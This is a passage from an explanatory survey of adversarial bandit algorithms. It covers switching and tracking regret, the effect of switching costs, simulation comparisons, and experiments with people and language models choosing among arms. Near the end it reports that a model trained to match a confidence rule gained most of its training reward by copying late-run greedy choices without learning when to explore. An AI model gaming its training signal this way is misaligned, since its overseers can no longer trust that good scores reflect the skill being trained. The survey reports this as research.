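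The proof treats each stretch between the benchmark's changes as a separate Exp3 problem. At the start of a stretch, weight sharing ensures that the new best arm has enough weight to recover, so the starting penalty is ln(K/α) instead of ln K. With α = 1/T, adding up the S + 1 stretches gives a regret of at most

(K/γ) × [(S + 1) ln(KT) + e] + (e − 1)γT,

where γ is the exploration rate. If the learner knows S, it can choose γ to make the bound about 2.63√(KT[(S + 1) ln(KT) + e]). In the example, this is about 1,760. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the rate is √((S + 1)KT), which many papers write as √(SKT).

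### Why more changes make the benchmark harder

After each change, the learner has to find the best arm again. *Adversarial Bandits against Arbitrary Strategies* (Kim and Yun, 2022) derives a lower bound on regret by applying the ordinary √(KT) bound separately to each stretch between changes. With four arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is of order 200 for a single stretch. If the rounds are divided into four stretches of 2,500, it is about 100 for each, or 400 in total. The bound therefore grows with the square root of the number of stretches.

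Wei, Hong and Lu (2017), in *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments*, proved that when the losses have no noise, a single change still forces regret of order √T under bandit feedback, while a learner with full information can keep its regret constant.

An office on route A can discover that B has improved only by trying B. If it tries B with probability ε each day, the tests add at most 0.5εT to its loss while B is bad. Once B improves, the office takes about 1/ε days to notice and loses 0.5 on each of those days. Over 10,000 days, the best ε is 1 per cent, and the losses from testing and waiting total about 100. If B improves S times, the waiting loss is S times as high, so the best ε rises to about √(S/T) and the regret to about √(ST).

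The number of changes is a poor measure of difficulty when losses drift slightly every day. *Optimal Exploration–Exploitation in a Multi-armed Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2019) instead uses the total variation V, which is the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any arm's average reward from one round to the next. The minimax regret against the best arm in each round is then of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), even though switching is free.

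A learner can get this rate by restarting every B rounds. Relearning adds about T√(K/B) to its regret, and drift within the blocks adds about VB. The best B balances these two terms, so the learner should restart more often when the environment changes more.

### When the number of changes is unknown

The learner needs to know S to choose γ for Exp3.S. If it chooses γ for no changes, its regret bound grows in proportion to S + 1 instead of √(S + 1). Preparing for changes that never come also increases regret. Mendelson and Tadmor show that any algorithm that restarts every T/d rounds has regret of at least (1/20)√(KdT) on some table without changes, which is √d times the usual lower bound.

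One earlier method, bandit-over-bandit, divides the horizon into equal intervals and runs a fresh copy of Exp3.S in each, using Exp3 to choose the copy's learning rate from a list. Kim and Yun instead run copies tuned for different values of S side by side and draw one in every round. Drawing a copy and then an arm makes the loss estimates noisier, which raises the exponent on T in the regret bound to 2/3.

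The table compares the bounds for four arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | No changes | 9 changes | 99 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3.S tuned for the correct S | 2,000 | 6,300 | 20,000 |
| Exp3.S tuned for no changes | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Bandit-over-bandit | 47,000 | 51,000 | 65,000 |
| Kim and Yun | 16,000 | 50,000 | 159,000 |

### How an adaptive adversary punishes exploration

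No algorithm can match the first row of the table for every S if the adversary reacts to the learner. In *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, Marinov and Zimmert (2021) considered a learner whose regret is at most of order C√(KT) against benchmarks with at most one change. For any S of at least order C², an adaptive adversary can force this learner's regret against benchmarks with S changes to be of order (S/C)√(KT), or T if that is smaller.

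If C = 1, the forced regret for 99 changes in the example above is of order 200,000, the same order as for Exp3.S tuned for no changes. So against such an adversary, a more sophisticated algorithm can improve on Exp3.S only by constant and logarithmic factors.

In the proof, the adversary provides a safe arm with an average loss of 1/2 − 7Δ/8. One of the other arms has an average loss of 1/2 − Δ, and the rest have 1/2. The learner can find the best arm only by playing these other arms. Once it has played them about K/(192Δ²) times, just before it could benefit from the search, the adversary picks a new best arm at random. A learner that keeps searching falls behind the safe arm. If it stops searching, the adversary stops changing the best arm, and the learner loses at least Δ/8 per round compared with that arm. The result holds even if the learner knows when each change happens.

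*Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) gave a simpler version with two arms, no noise and a known number of changes. Route A always has a loss of 0.5. Route B's loss is usually 1 and sometimes falls to 0, but the adversary raises it back to 1 as soon as the office tries that route. The product of the regret against a fixed route and the regret against the best route each day is at least of order ST. With a million rounds and S = 100, a learner that keeps its regret against a fixed route at 1,000 may have a regret of 100,000 against the best route each day, compared with about 10,000 for a learner that aims only to reduce the second kind of regret.

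### Why a fixed table leaves more room

An oblivious adversary cannot respond to the office's discovery of B's good period by ending it. The office can therefore stay on B and gain half a unit a day compared with always taking A. These gains can offset the losses from the tests.

Qian and Wei illustrate this by dividing T rounds into √T epochs of √T rounds each, so a million rounds make 1,000 epochs of 1,000 rounds. In each epoch, B is good for one period of L rounds. The office doesn't know L, which is at most 500. It can stay on A for the whole epoch, or it can test B with a probability of about 3.2 per cent in each round and follow B while it remains good.

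| Choice for one epoch | Regret against always taking A | Regret against the best route in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on A | 0 | L/2 |
| Test B | at most 32 − L/2 | at most 32 |

If the office knew L, it could test B only when L was above about 63. Its regret per epoch would then be at most 0 against always taking A and about 32 against the best route, or 32,000 over all epochs. The office doesn't know L, but it can estimate L from the epochs in which it tests B. Blackwell approachability, a method for controlling several totals at once, then lets it keep its total regret to the order of √T = 1,000 against always taking A and T^(3/4), about 32,000, against the best route. An adaptive adversary could force either the first regret to order T^(5/8), about 5,600, or the second to order T^(7/8), about 178,000.

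Their full algorithm extends this to any number of arms and achieves the best rates for both benchmarks, up to logarithmic factors. It requires losses without noise and a known number of changes in the losses.

### Zhang's algorithm for every number of changes

*Toward Optimal Switching Regret for Multi-Armed Bandits with Oblivious Adversary* (Zhang, September 2026) removed both requirements. On any fixed table, a single algorithm has expected regret of order √((S + 1)KT) ln⁴ T for every S at once, without knowing S. This answered a question that Auer, Gajane and Ortner had left open in 2019.

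The main learner is a version of Exp3.S that starts with a low learning rate η, suited to a benchmark that never changes. Its regret is roughly (S + 1) ln T/η + ηKT, so the best rate grows like √(S + 1). The best rate for 64 stretches is eight times the best rate for one, a difference of three doublings. The algorithm therefore has to determine when to double its rate without being given S.

If the main learner falls far behind a changing benchmark, there must be periods in which a single arm does much better than the learner. The algorithm looks for such periods by running a small subroutine on each interval of a fixed grid. The grid contains single rounds, pairs such as 1–2 and 3–4, groups of four such as 1–4 and 5–8, and so on. Any stretch of the benchmark splits into a small number of these intervals. Rounds 4 to 11, for example, split into 4, 5–8, 9–10 and 11. Only one interval of each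 length is active at a time, so with a horizon of 10,000 rounds, at most 14 subroutines run at once.

In each round, the algorithm tosses a fair coin to decide between two actions:

- It draws an arm from the main learner's probabilities and updates only the main learner.
- It leaves the main learner unchanged and tests the subroutines' suggestions. Each active subroutine moves a little probability towards arms that have done well in its interval, and the algorithm uses the observed loss to update the subroutines.

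Each subroutine starts with almost all its weight on following the main learner, so the many subroutines that find nothing useful add little to the regret. Each also draws its learning rate at random, because nobody knows in advance how large an improvement its interval contains. Most learning rates can detect a large improvement, but detecting a small one requires a high rate.

The algorithm keeps a running credit, which estimates how much loss the tests have saved. After each test round, it adds the observed loss times (q/p − 1), where q is the main learner's probability for the chosen arm and p is the probability actually used. Suppose two arms have losses of 1 and 0, and a test lowers the probability of the bad arm from 0.9 to 0.8. If the learner draws the bad arm, the credit rises by 0.125. Otherwise, it doesn't change. The average increase is 0.1, which equals the expected loss that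 the test saved.

When the credit reaches 4KTη, the algorithm restarts the main learner with twice the learning rate, clears the subroutines and resets the credit to zero. The higher rate makes the algorithm more responsive but increases the main learner's regret by an amount of order KTη. By then, the tests have already reduced regret by about as much.

The proof works only if the losses don't depend on the learner's draws. An adaptive adversary could end each improvement as soon as a test detected it, so the result doesn't contradict Marinov and Zimmert's. The factor ln⁴ T makes the bound useless for short horizons. Ignoring constants, with four arms and no changes, the bound falls below T only after more than a trillion rounds.

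### Tracking changes when each switch has a cost

The few switches that suffice for independent payoffs are not enough if the payoffs can change even once. In Simchi-Levi and Xu's schedule for four arms and a million rounds, the learner spends the last 984,000 rounds on one arm, so it would never notice that another had improved. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* gives a related lower bound for learners that update only after each batch. With T rounds, N batches and at least one change, regret is at least of order T/N, or 50,000 for 20 batches in a million rounds. The paper leaves open the exact rates for different numbers of changes.

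A switching cost does little harm if a single test shows whether an arm has improved. In the noise-free example with one change, testing route B adds 0.5 to the office's loss without a switching cost, and 2.5 if each of the two switches adds one unit. With the switching cost, the office should test B about once every 224 days instead of every 100. Its regret over 10,000 days rises from about 100 to about 224, but still grows like √T.

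The T^(2/3) lower bound of Dekel and colleagues applies when the learner needs many comparisons to tell two arms apart. Applying it separately to S + 1 equal stretches, each with a new best arm, gives a lower bound of order ((S + 1)K)^(1/3) T^(2/3) for a unit switching cost, up to logarithmic factors. *Non-stationary Online Learning with Memory and Non-stochastic Control* (2021) uses the same splitting argument for full information, starting from a lower bound of order √(λT) for a fixed benchmark and a switching cost of λ.

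If the learner knows S, blocking matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The blocking method of Arora and colleagues also works for switching regret, so the learner can run Exp3.S over blocks of B rounds. The main part of its regret, including switching costs, is of order √((S + 1)KTB) + T/B. The best block length is about (T/((S + 1)K))^(1/3). The table below gives results for four arms and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

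| Stretches in the benchmark | Best block length | Regret with a unit switching cost | Regret with free switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 15,900 | 2,000 |
| 8 | 31 | 31,700 | 5,700 |
| 64 | 16 | 63,500 | 16,000 |

A learner that has to track changes should therefore use shorter blocks and switch more often, even though the switching cost is still one unit per switch. With eight stretches, the benchmark changes arm only seven times, but the learner may switch about 32,000 times, twice as often as with a fixed benchmark. As changes become more frequent, the switching cost raises the regret by a smaller factor, from about eight with one stretch to four with 64.

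If S is unknown, the learner could run Zhang's algorithm over blocks of about (T/K)^(1/3) rounds. Against an oblivious adversary, this gives regret of order √(S + 1) × K^(1/3) T^(2/3) for every S, up to logarithmic factors. For 64 stretches in the example above, that is about 127,000, twice the rate for known S. Zhang's analysis assumes no switching cost, and Gan's exact rate with switching costs covers only a fixed benchmark. Neither result shows whether a single algorithm can achieve the known-S rate for every S.

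## Simulations and practical use

Worst-case theorems give little information about how much an algorithm will lose on a typical problem. With eight arms, a million rounds and a switching cost of one unit, the guarantee for Tsallis-Switch is about 123,000, while the strongest lower bound is 141. Simulations can show how an algorithm performs on particular kinds of data and how much a badly chosen parameter worsens the results. They also make regret easy to measure, because the experimenter has the whole table of losses and can add up what each arm would have lost.

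A simulation covers only the loss tables someone chose to try, so it can't establish a worst case. Thompson sampling is a popular method for random payoffs. In published tests, it had the lowest regret when payoffs were random but almost linear regret on a simple table with shifting losses.

### Independent payoffs favour Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average payoff. In each round, it draws one value from each distribution and plays the arm with the best draw. Zimmert and Seldin compared Thompson sampling with UCB1 (a confidence rule), Exp3, Tsallis-INF, and two algorithms designed for both random and adversarial losses, Exp3++ and Broad. They varied the number of arms and the gap between them, ran each experiment for up to 10 million rounds, and repeated it 100 times.

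When losses were drawn independently, Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, followed closely by a version of Tsallis-INF with less noisy loss estimates, and then by ordinary Tsallis-INF. UCB1, Exp3 and Exp3++ were roughly level with one another. Broad had such large constants that Zimmert and Seldin ruled it out for practical use. The less noisy version of Tsallis-INF subtracts 1/2 from the observed loss before dividing by the arm's probability, then adds 1/2 back. Because losses lie between 0 and 1, the shifted loss is at most 1/2 in absolute value, which cuts the main variance term in the proof to a quarter.

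UCB1 has a logarithmic guarantee on such data and Exp3 does not, yet UCB1 had no clear advantage over these horizons. The size of Thompson sampling's lead and the ranking of the other algorithms depend on the test. *Bandits with adversarial scaling* (2020) compares algorithms on two arms with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.8. Thompson sampling was far ahead of every other algorithm, Broad did about as well as UCB and Tsallis-INF, and Exp3++ did somewhat worse.

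### Shifting payoffs reverse the ranking

In their second experiment, Zimmert and Seldin kept the gap between the best arm and the others constant but moved all the average losses up and down together. In some phases, the best arm had an average loss of 0 and the others Δ. In the rest, the averages were 1 − Δ and 1. Each phase lasted 1.6 times as long as the one before.

UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, while the shifts hardly affected the other algorithms. Suppose Δ is 0.1 and an office has used the best route mostly in a busy phase, so that route's average recorded loss is near 0.9. If the office tries a worse route in a quiet phase, it records losses near 0.1 and prefers that route, although the best route would now have a loss of 0. The adversarial algorithms avoid this mistake because they keep trying both routes and correct each loss for the probability of choosing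 that route.

Such shifts can arise without a hostile opponent. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two options in each round and sees only which one wins. One approach uses two bandit algorithms, each picking one of the options. Suppose option A has a value of 0.8 and option B a value of 0.6, and an option's chance of winning is 1/2 plus half the difference in value. If the other algorithm picks A, then A wins with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.4. If it picks B, those probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.5. The gap stays at 0.1, but both probabilities change whenever the other algorithm changes its choice. Zimmert and Seldin therefore recommend Tsallis-INF for this problem and advise against UCB and Thompson sampling.

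### How much tuning matters

An algorithm's guarantee usually assumes a particular learning rate, and a user may choose a poor one. Neu tested the effect of this choice by multiplying the recommended rates of Exp3, Exp3.P and Exp3-IX by factors from 0.01 to 100, with 50 runs for each setting. Exp3-IX uses implicit exploration instead of the forced exploration in Exp3.P.

The test had ten arms and a million rounds, with every loss either 0 or 1. Eight arms had an average loss of 0.5 throughout, and arm 9 had 0.4. Arm 10 had an average loss of 0.6 in the first half and 0.1 in the second. Arm 10 finished as the best single arm, but its total loss fell below arm 9's only after about 833,000 rounds. A learner that always played arm 9 would have a regret of about 50,000. One that moved from arm 9 to arm 10 at the halfway point would have a regret of about −100,000, because it would do better than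 any single arm.

Exp3-IX had much lower regret than Exp3.P. It was also much less sensitive than Exp3 to the learning rate after the losses changed. These results support the theoretical case for implicit exploration, but they cover only one pattern of losses.

Neu also noticed in several experiments that the algorithms with implicit exploration still drew every arm roughly √T times, or about 1,000 times in a million rounds, although nothing in them requires this. If there are nine inferior arms and each visit lasts one round, that could mean up to 18,000 switches. Removing forced exploration therefore doesn't make an algorithm suitable for problems with high switching costs.

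### When blocks are worth using

Rouyer and colleagues compared Tsallis-Switch, which plays arms in growing blocks, with Tsallis-INF, Exp3 and a version of Exp3 with fixed blocks. They also included BaSE, an algorithm by Gao and colleagues that updates only a few times and drops arms that look worse. They used eight arms in every test and plotted regret and the number of switches separately.

The first two tests used independent losses of 0 or 1, with one best arm. The calculation below shows how much the learner loses in each test by leaving the best arm for a single round on an inferior arm and then returning.

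| Setting | Gap between arms | Cost per switch | Extra loss from the visit | Cost of the two switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Hard | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 2 |

In the easy setting, Tsallis-INF without blocks did best. Because the gap was large, even algorithms without blocks were soon switching rarely, and the cost per switch was low. In the hard setting, switching costs made up most of the total, so an algorithm with low ordinary regret could still do badly. With no switching cost and a gap of 0.05, Tsallis-INF and Tsallis-Switch performed almost identically and beat Exp3 and BaSE.

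The researchers then let the losses shift in phases, as Zimmert and Seldin had done. When the switching cost was low, Tsallis-Switch did about as well as the algorithms without blocks. At that cost, its blocks are single rounds for roughly the first 5,700 rounds, so it has little time to fall behind. When the switching cost was high, it did much better than the algorithms without blocks.

BaSE dropped the best arm in some runs and had high regret when its updates were evenly spaced. It did very well on this table when the intervals between updates grew geometrically, even though it has no guarantee against an adversary.

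Both versions of BaSE had linear regret on a table of losses designed to exploit their weakness, while Tsallis-Switch had low regret and made few switches. In this table, one arm has a loss of 0 and the others a loss of 1 for the first √(KT ln(KT)) rounds, and then all the losses reverse. With eight arms and a million rounds, the reversal comes after about 11,300 rounds, just over 1 per cent of the horizon. A learner that permanently drops the other seven arms before then has a regret of about 977,000.

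*Better Best of Both Worlds Bounds for Bandits with Switching Costs* gives a stronger guarantee than Tsallis-Switch when one arm is best by a constant gap, but it reports no simulations. In the hard setting above, with a gap of 0.05 and a million rounds, neither algorithm's improved bound falls below the adversarial rate of 20,000, ignoring constants. We would therefore need a direct comparison to learn which algorithm loses less in that setting.

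### Several equally good arms

Without switching costs, more good arms make the problem easier. Zimmert and Seldin tested this with one inferior arm, whose average loss was 9/16, and a growing number of best arms with an average loss of 7/16. Over 1,000 runs, the regret of Tsallis-INF fell as they added best arms.

The result reversed when each switch cost one unit. Rouyer and colleagues kept eight arms and a gap of 0.2, and raised the number of best arms from one to seven. The regret of Tsallis-Switch, including switching costs, clearly increased because moves between equally good arms still have a cost.

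These experiments suggest that assuming a single best arm only simplifies the proof when switching is free, but is necessary for the improved rates when switching is costly. Amir and colleagues, who proposed the stronger guarantee, interpreted the second experiment the same way but left the question open. With eight arms, a million rounds and a unit cost, their algorithm starts using blocks after 20,000 switches. If seven arms tie and the algorithm draws them about equally often, it switches in six rounds out of seven and reaches this limit after about 23,000 rounds, after which it has only the T^(2/3) guarantee of ordinary blocking.

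### Replaying classroom experiments

A replay tests an algorithm on recorded outcomes instead of in a live system. *Adversarial bandits for drawing generalizable conclusions in non-adversarial experiments* (Yang, Zhang and Rafferty, 2022) uses data from 22 randomised experiments on ASSISTments, an online homework platform. The experiments covered 14,947 students, mostly doing mathematics, and each compared two versions of an assignment. Whenever an algorithm assigned a simulated student to a version, the researchers drew an outcome at random from those recorded for real students who had used that version. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of algorithm and dataset.

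The reward was 30 minus the number of problems a student attempted before completing the assignment, or 0 if the student never finished or needed 30 or more problems. The researchers compared Thompson sampling, three members of the Exp3 family, and uniform random assignment, the usual method in experiments.

They measured rewards and statistical power (the probability that a test detects a real difference) on the seven datasets with the largest effects. To measure false positives, they pooled the outcomes of the two versions in all 22 datasets, so that no real difference remained.

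| Assignment method | Average reward | Power | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 16.34 | 40% | 8.7% |
| Exp3 | 15.74 | 59% | 5.2% |
| Exp3++ | 15.69 | 61% | 5.1% |
| Exp3.1 | 15.64 | 61% | 5.1% |
| Uniform | 15.54 | 62% | 5.1% |

Thompson sampling helped the students in the experiment most, but it missed a real difference in 60 per cent of trials, compared with 38 per cent under uniform assignment. The Exp3 family kept most of the statistical power of uniform assignment, but gave students only 12 to 24 per cent of the benefit of Thompson sampling. Of the three algorithms in the family, only Exp3 itself had significantly lower power than uniform assignment.

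The algorithms also affected the estimated averages. If a version does badly at first by chance, the algorithm assigns fewer students to it, so there are fewer later results to correct the low estimate. Thompson sampling underestimated the worse version by about 0.76 problems, while Exp3 and Exp3++ underestimated it by about 0.04.

The Exp3 family did so well on these measures partly because it learned slowly. Yang and colleagues ran Exp3 with an exploration rate of 0.05. At that rate, if one version's reward is higher by 0.1 on the algorithm's scale from 0 to 1 (a difference of three problems), Exp3 assigns the better version with a probability of only about 58 per cent after 129 students, the size of the smallest experiment, and about 76 per cent after 500. These probabilities hold if the reward estimates equal their expected values. Exp3 therefore stays fairly close to uniform assignment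 over a few hundred students.

Yang and colleagues also simulated experiments with 250 students in which one condition had more variable outcomes. The Exp3 family had about the same power as uniform assignment. The researchers had expected adversarial algorithms to do better, because a test is more sensitive if the more variable condition gets more students. Thompson sampling had more power when the better condition was more variable, and much less when the worse one was.

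The size of this loss depends on how the error in each condition's average changes with the number of students. Suppose one condition has a standard deviation of 5 and the other 1. With 125 students in each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.46. If the algorithm instead sends 90 per cent of the students to the better condition, the error falls to 0.39 if that condition is the more variable one, but rises to 1.00 if the worse condition is more variable. Researchers seldom know in advance which case applies.

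These replays applied no penalty for changing condition between one student and the next, so they don't measure the effect of switching costs. They do show a benefit of continuing to explore, since balanced assignment gives better evidence about both versions. The outcomes were random draws from a fixed pool, so the replays also couldn't test the adversarial setting, where Exp3 has its main advantage. In a real classroom, stronger students may finish their homework first, and the algorithm may have to assign a student before the previous student's result is available.

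### Where switching has a real price

An edge server is a small server close to its users, with room for only a few machine-learning models. *Adversarial Combinatorial Bandits with Switching Costs* (2024) describes a learner that chooses which models to keep on such a server and incurs a cost for each model it downloads from the cloud. A server that holds three of 20 models has 1,140 possible sets, and switching from one set to another takes one to three downloads. A fixed cost per change would therefore overstate the cost of small changes relative to large ones.

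*Learning the Optimal Path and DNN Partition for Collaborative Edge Inference* (2024) considers a device that shares the work of running a neural network with several servers. The learner chooses a path through the servers and how to divide the network among them, and changing the path has a cost. Earlier work by the same researchers covered only the choice of a single server and ignored switching costs. Gan also gives the example of wireless monitoring, where a device must interrupt reception to change channel.

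In control problems, switching controllers can also distort the learner's measurements. A new controller for a heating system starts at the temperature the previous one left, so its first results partly reflect the previous controller's actions. According to *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, earlier bandit methods used batches to reduce this effect by keeping each controller running for a minimum time. Longer batches therefore give better evidence about each controller and also reduce switching costs.

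### Choosing a wireless network

*Shrewd Selection Speeds Surfing* (2017) studied devices that repeatedly choose among wireless networks. The networks slow down as more devices join, so each device's choice affects the others. Exp3 performed poorly, even though its theoretical guarantee seemed to suit the problem. In some simulations, it needed the equivalent of more than 14 days to settle, and it did not account for the time lost when a device changes networks.

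Adding this lost time directly to a network's loss would be misleading, because it would penalise fast networks that take a long time to join. Suppose a device reviews its choice every 15 seconds. One network delivers 20 megabits a second but takes five seconds to join, while another delivers 15 and connects immediately. In its first 15 seconds, the faster network averages only 13.3 megabits a second, so a device that changes network at every review will rate it below the slower one. If the device stays for a minute, the average rises to 18.3.

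The theoretical blocking rule gives a sensible length of stay in this example. Losing five seconds out of 15 is a switching cost of at most about a third of a unit. With three networks and one day of use, or 5,760 rounds, the formula c^(2/3) (T/K)^(1/3) gives blocks of about six rounds, or 90 seconds. The faster network then averages 18.9 megabits a second in each new block. But a user who walks out of range just after a block begins might wait nearly 90 seconds for the device to choose again.

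The researchers designed a modified algorithm, Smart EXP3, and tested it in simulations, in controlled experiments and on real networks in everyday conditions. They report that it settled relatively fast, switched less and shared capacity fairly among devices. The tests on real networks are stronger evidence of practical value than the simulations because they include real connection delays and other people's traffic. But these tests can't measure regret directly, because a device on one network can't observe what it would have received on another at the same moment.

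## Experiments with people and language models

People who can switch for free often keep switching between two options long after they could have settled on the better one. Charging for each switch stops most of this, but it also leaves some people on the worse option. In *The effect of switching costs on choice-inertia and its consequences*, Ashby and Teodorescu (2019) measured both effects in two online experiments.

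### Charging people for each switch

In the first experiment, 131 people chose 50 times between the options in each of three pairs. After each choice they saw how many points they had earned, which was a fixed amount plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3. The options in one pair had equal average payoffs, and in the other two pairs the better option averaged 6 or 12 points more. Each person knew from the start that they would lose 0, 10 or 20 points for each switch, depending on their group.

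In the second experiment, 253 new people each made 100 choices between the same two options, which had a payoff gap of 6 or 12 points. The two options swapped payoffs after the 50th choice.

The table shows what people did over ten choices near the end of each set of 50, leaving out the pair with equal payoffs. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's rounded percentages.

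| Payoffs | Charge per switch | Always chose the better option | Always chose the worse option | Used both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 58% | 0% | 42% |
| Fixed | 10 | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| Fixed | 20 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Swapped halfway | 0 | 48% | 3% | 49% |
| Swapped halfway | 10 | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| Swapped halfway | 20 | 63% | 26% | 11% |

A charge of 10 points removed most of the late switching, and doubling the charge had little further effect. The charge helped some people stay with the better option but kept others on the worse one. When all choices are counted, not only the late ones, higher charges made people less likely to choose the better option in both experiments.

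The charge for switching was too small to justify staying on the worse option. With fixed payoffs, a gap of 6 points and a charge of 20, someone who moved to the better option at choice 38 would have gained 58 points by the end. Trying both options at the start was also worthwhile. Trying the second option straight after the first would have gained 274 points if it was better and lost 46 if it was worse (6 for the poor choice and 40 for switching there and back). Someone who tries each option once can identify the better one about 92 per cent of the time.

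Ashby and Teodorescu could not tell whether people explored too little at the start, or knew which option was better but did not realize that switching would gain them more than it cost. The stakes were also very low. Forty points were worth one cent, so even 300 points came to only 7.5 cents. Staying with one option also saved a little time on each choice.

In the second experiment, someone who kept the same option for all 100 choices had no regret on average. But with a gap of 6 points, a person who started on the better option and moved once after the swap would have earned 280 points more, even after a 20-point charge for switching. People responded to the swap by switching more, and they recovered better when the gap was 12 points. The group sizes are unclear, because the numbers of participants given for the three charges add up to only 120 of the 253.

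These charges are exactly what the theory means by switching costs, but the worst-case theorems are almost uninformative for a task this short. For two arms and 100 rounds, Dekel and colleagues' lower bound on regret is about 0.04 units. The payoffs were also independent draws apart from the swap, so one or two well-timed switches were enough to do well.

In the task used in *Beyond reward learning deficits*, participants chose among three options whose chances of reward drifted slowly and independently. Participants with early psychosis switched too often, whether or not their last choice had earned a reward, and they chose the best option less often. This is a correlation, and the experiment did not test whether making them switch less would have improved their choices.

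### When an adversary places the rewards

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested people against an adversary that reacted to their choices. Each of 157 people chose 100 times between two squares and earned a cent whenever the chosen square held a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would hold a reward. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the session.

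Training the adversary took far more games than human volunteers could play. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played an earlier version of the game, and then trained the adversary against this network. When the adversary was tested on people, they chose the target 70 per cent of the time.

In simulations, the adversary began by rewarding the target repeatedly. Once the simulated player was likely to stay there, the adversary placed rewards on the other square, where the player would not find them. If the player tried the other square and got nothing, they tended to return to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other square in the next round to use it up without the player noticing.

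These tactics depended on the learner. An adversary trained against the model that imitated people moved a standard learning algorithm to the target only 55 per cent of the time, and one trained against that algorithm moved the model to the target only 58 per cent of the time.

The game came from a competition announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, in which researchers designed ways of placing the rewards. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe the winning entry, which relied on people's attraction to regular patterns. It first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, every fourth and every fifth. If a person chose the other option, the pattern paused and resumed only after they returned to the target. The 262 participants chose the target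 69.8 per cent of the time.

A player who always chose the same option in this game would have earned exactly 25 rewards, whatever the adversary did. This makes 25 the benchmark for both ordinary regret and policy regret. A player who tossed a coin in every round would also have earned 25 on average, and the adversary could not have exploited them. The 262 people also earned about 25 on average, so the bias did not leave them worse off than always choosing one option would have.

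They could have earned more by using both options. Those who gave each option between 40 and 60 per cent of their choices earned 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest. But this is only a correlation, since participants chose their own splits, and an even split does not imply frequent switching. A person who chooses one option 50 times and then the other 50 times switches only once, and a 70–30 split over 100 choices can involve anywhere from one switch to 60. Both studies show that an adversary can steer people, but because neither reports how often people switched, we cannot tell whether they switched too much or too little.

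Dezfouli and colleagues also tested an adversary in a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a person could invest up to 20 units, which the experimenter tripled and passed to the adversary. The adversary chose how much to repay. When trained to maximise its own earnings, it repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and repaid nothing in the last round. Investing more after good repayments therefore worked well early on but badly later.

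### Language models that play bandits

A language model can play a bandit if a program describes the past results in text and prompts it to choose the next arm. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5, all now several generations old. These models often settled on a poor arm early when instructed to maximise reward by "pulling the arm with the highest probability of success". They explored more when the instructions included "finding out" which arm that was.

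With the better wording, GPT-4 did about as well as standard bandit algorithms on two arms whose chances of success differed by at least 0.4. It did worse when the difference was 0.2.

Training can correct one error and introduce another. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen 2.5 models on bandits with 50 rounds and tested them on bandits with 300. Some models learned by imitating worked examples of the confidence rule. Others learned by trial and error, with rewards based either on the bandit's payoffs or on whether they chose the same arm as the confidence rule.

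The next table gives results for the larger model on five arms with noisy payoffs. The last column counts the test runs in which the player never chose the best arm after round 150. The greedy rule in the last row always plays the arm with the highest average payoff so far.

| Player | Average reward | Share of choices on the best arm | Runs that abandoned the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 0 of 64 |
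| Trained on the bandit's payoffs | 1.01 | 80% | 3 of 64 |
| Trained on worked examples | 1.05 | 81% | 4 of 64 |
| Trained to match the confidence rule | 1.05 | 86% | 6 of 64 |
| Confidence rule | 1.04 | 81% | 3 of 64 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 79% | 0 of 64 |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 16 of 64 |

The untrained model explored too much. It never gave up on the best arm, but over 300 rounds it earned about 75 units less than the confidence rule. Training removed most of this loss, but in a few runs the trained models settled permanently on the wrong arm. These failures are too few to rank the training methods, since six runs out of 64 is not clearly different from three.

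The explanations the models wrote before choosing are better evidence of what changed. The model trained to match the confidence rule nearly always used a slightly different formula. In the original rule, the margin added to an arm's average grows with the total number of rounds, so the learner eventually returns to every arm. In the model's version, the margin depends only on how often the learner has played that arm. With the experiment's setting, the original margin for an arm played twice is 0.70 after 50 rounds and 0.84 after 300, while the model's margin stays at 0.37 until the learner plays the arm again.

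Chen and colleagues attribute this to the confidence rule mostly picking the arm with the best average late in a run, when its margins are small. A model can therefore collect most of the training reward by doing the same, without learning when to explore.

All payoffs in this study came from fixed distributions, so an abandoned arm never improved and no adversary took advantage of patterns in the models' choices. The high average rewards therefore don't show how the trained models would perform on adversarial losses.

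### How names and minus signs affect exploration

The names of the arms don't affect a bandit algorithm, but a language model may use them as evidence. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three arms that always paid 75, 50 and 25. They labelled the arms either with random codes or with the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In a misleading version, they swapped "Highest" and "Lowest".

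Regret scores range from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst. The scores below are for a prompt that told the model it was playing a bandit.

| Player | Random codes | Helpful labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
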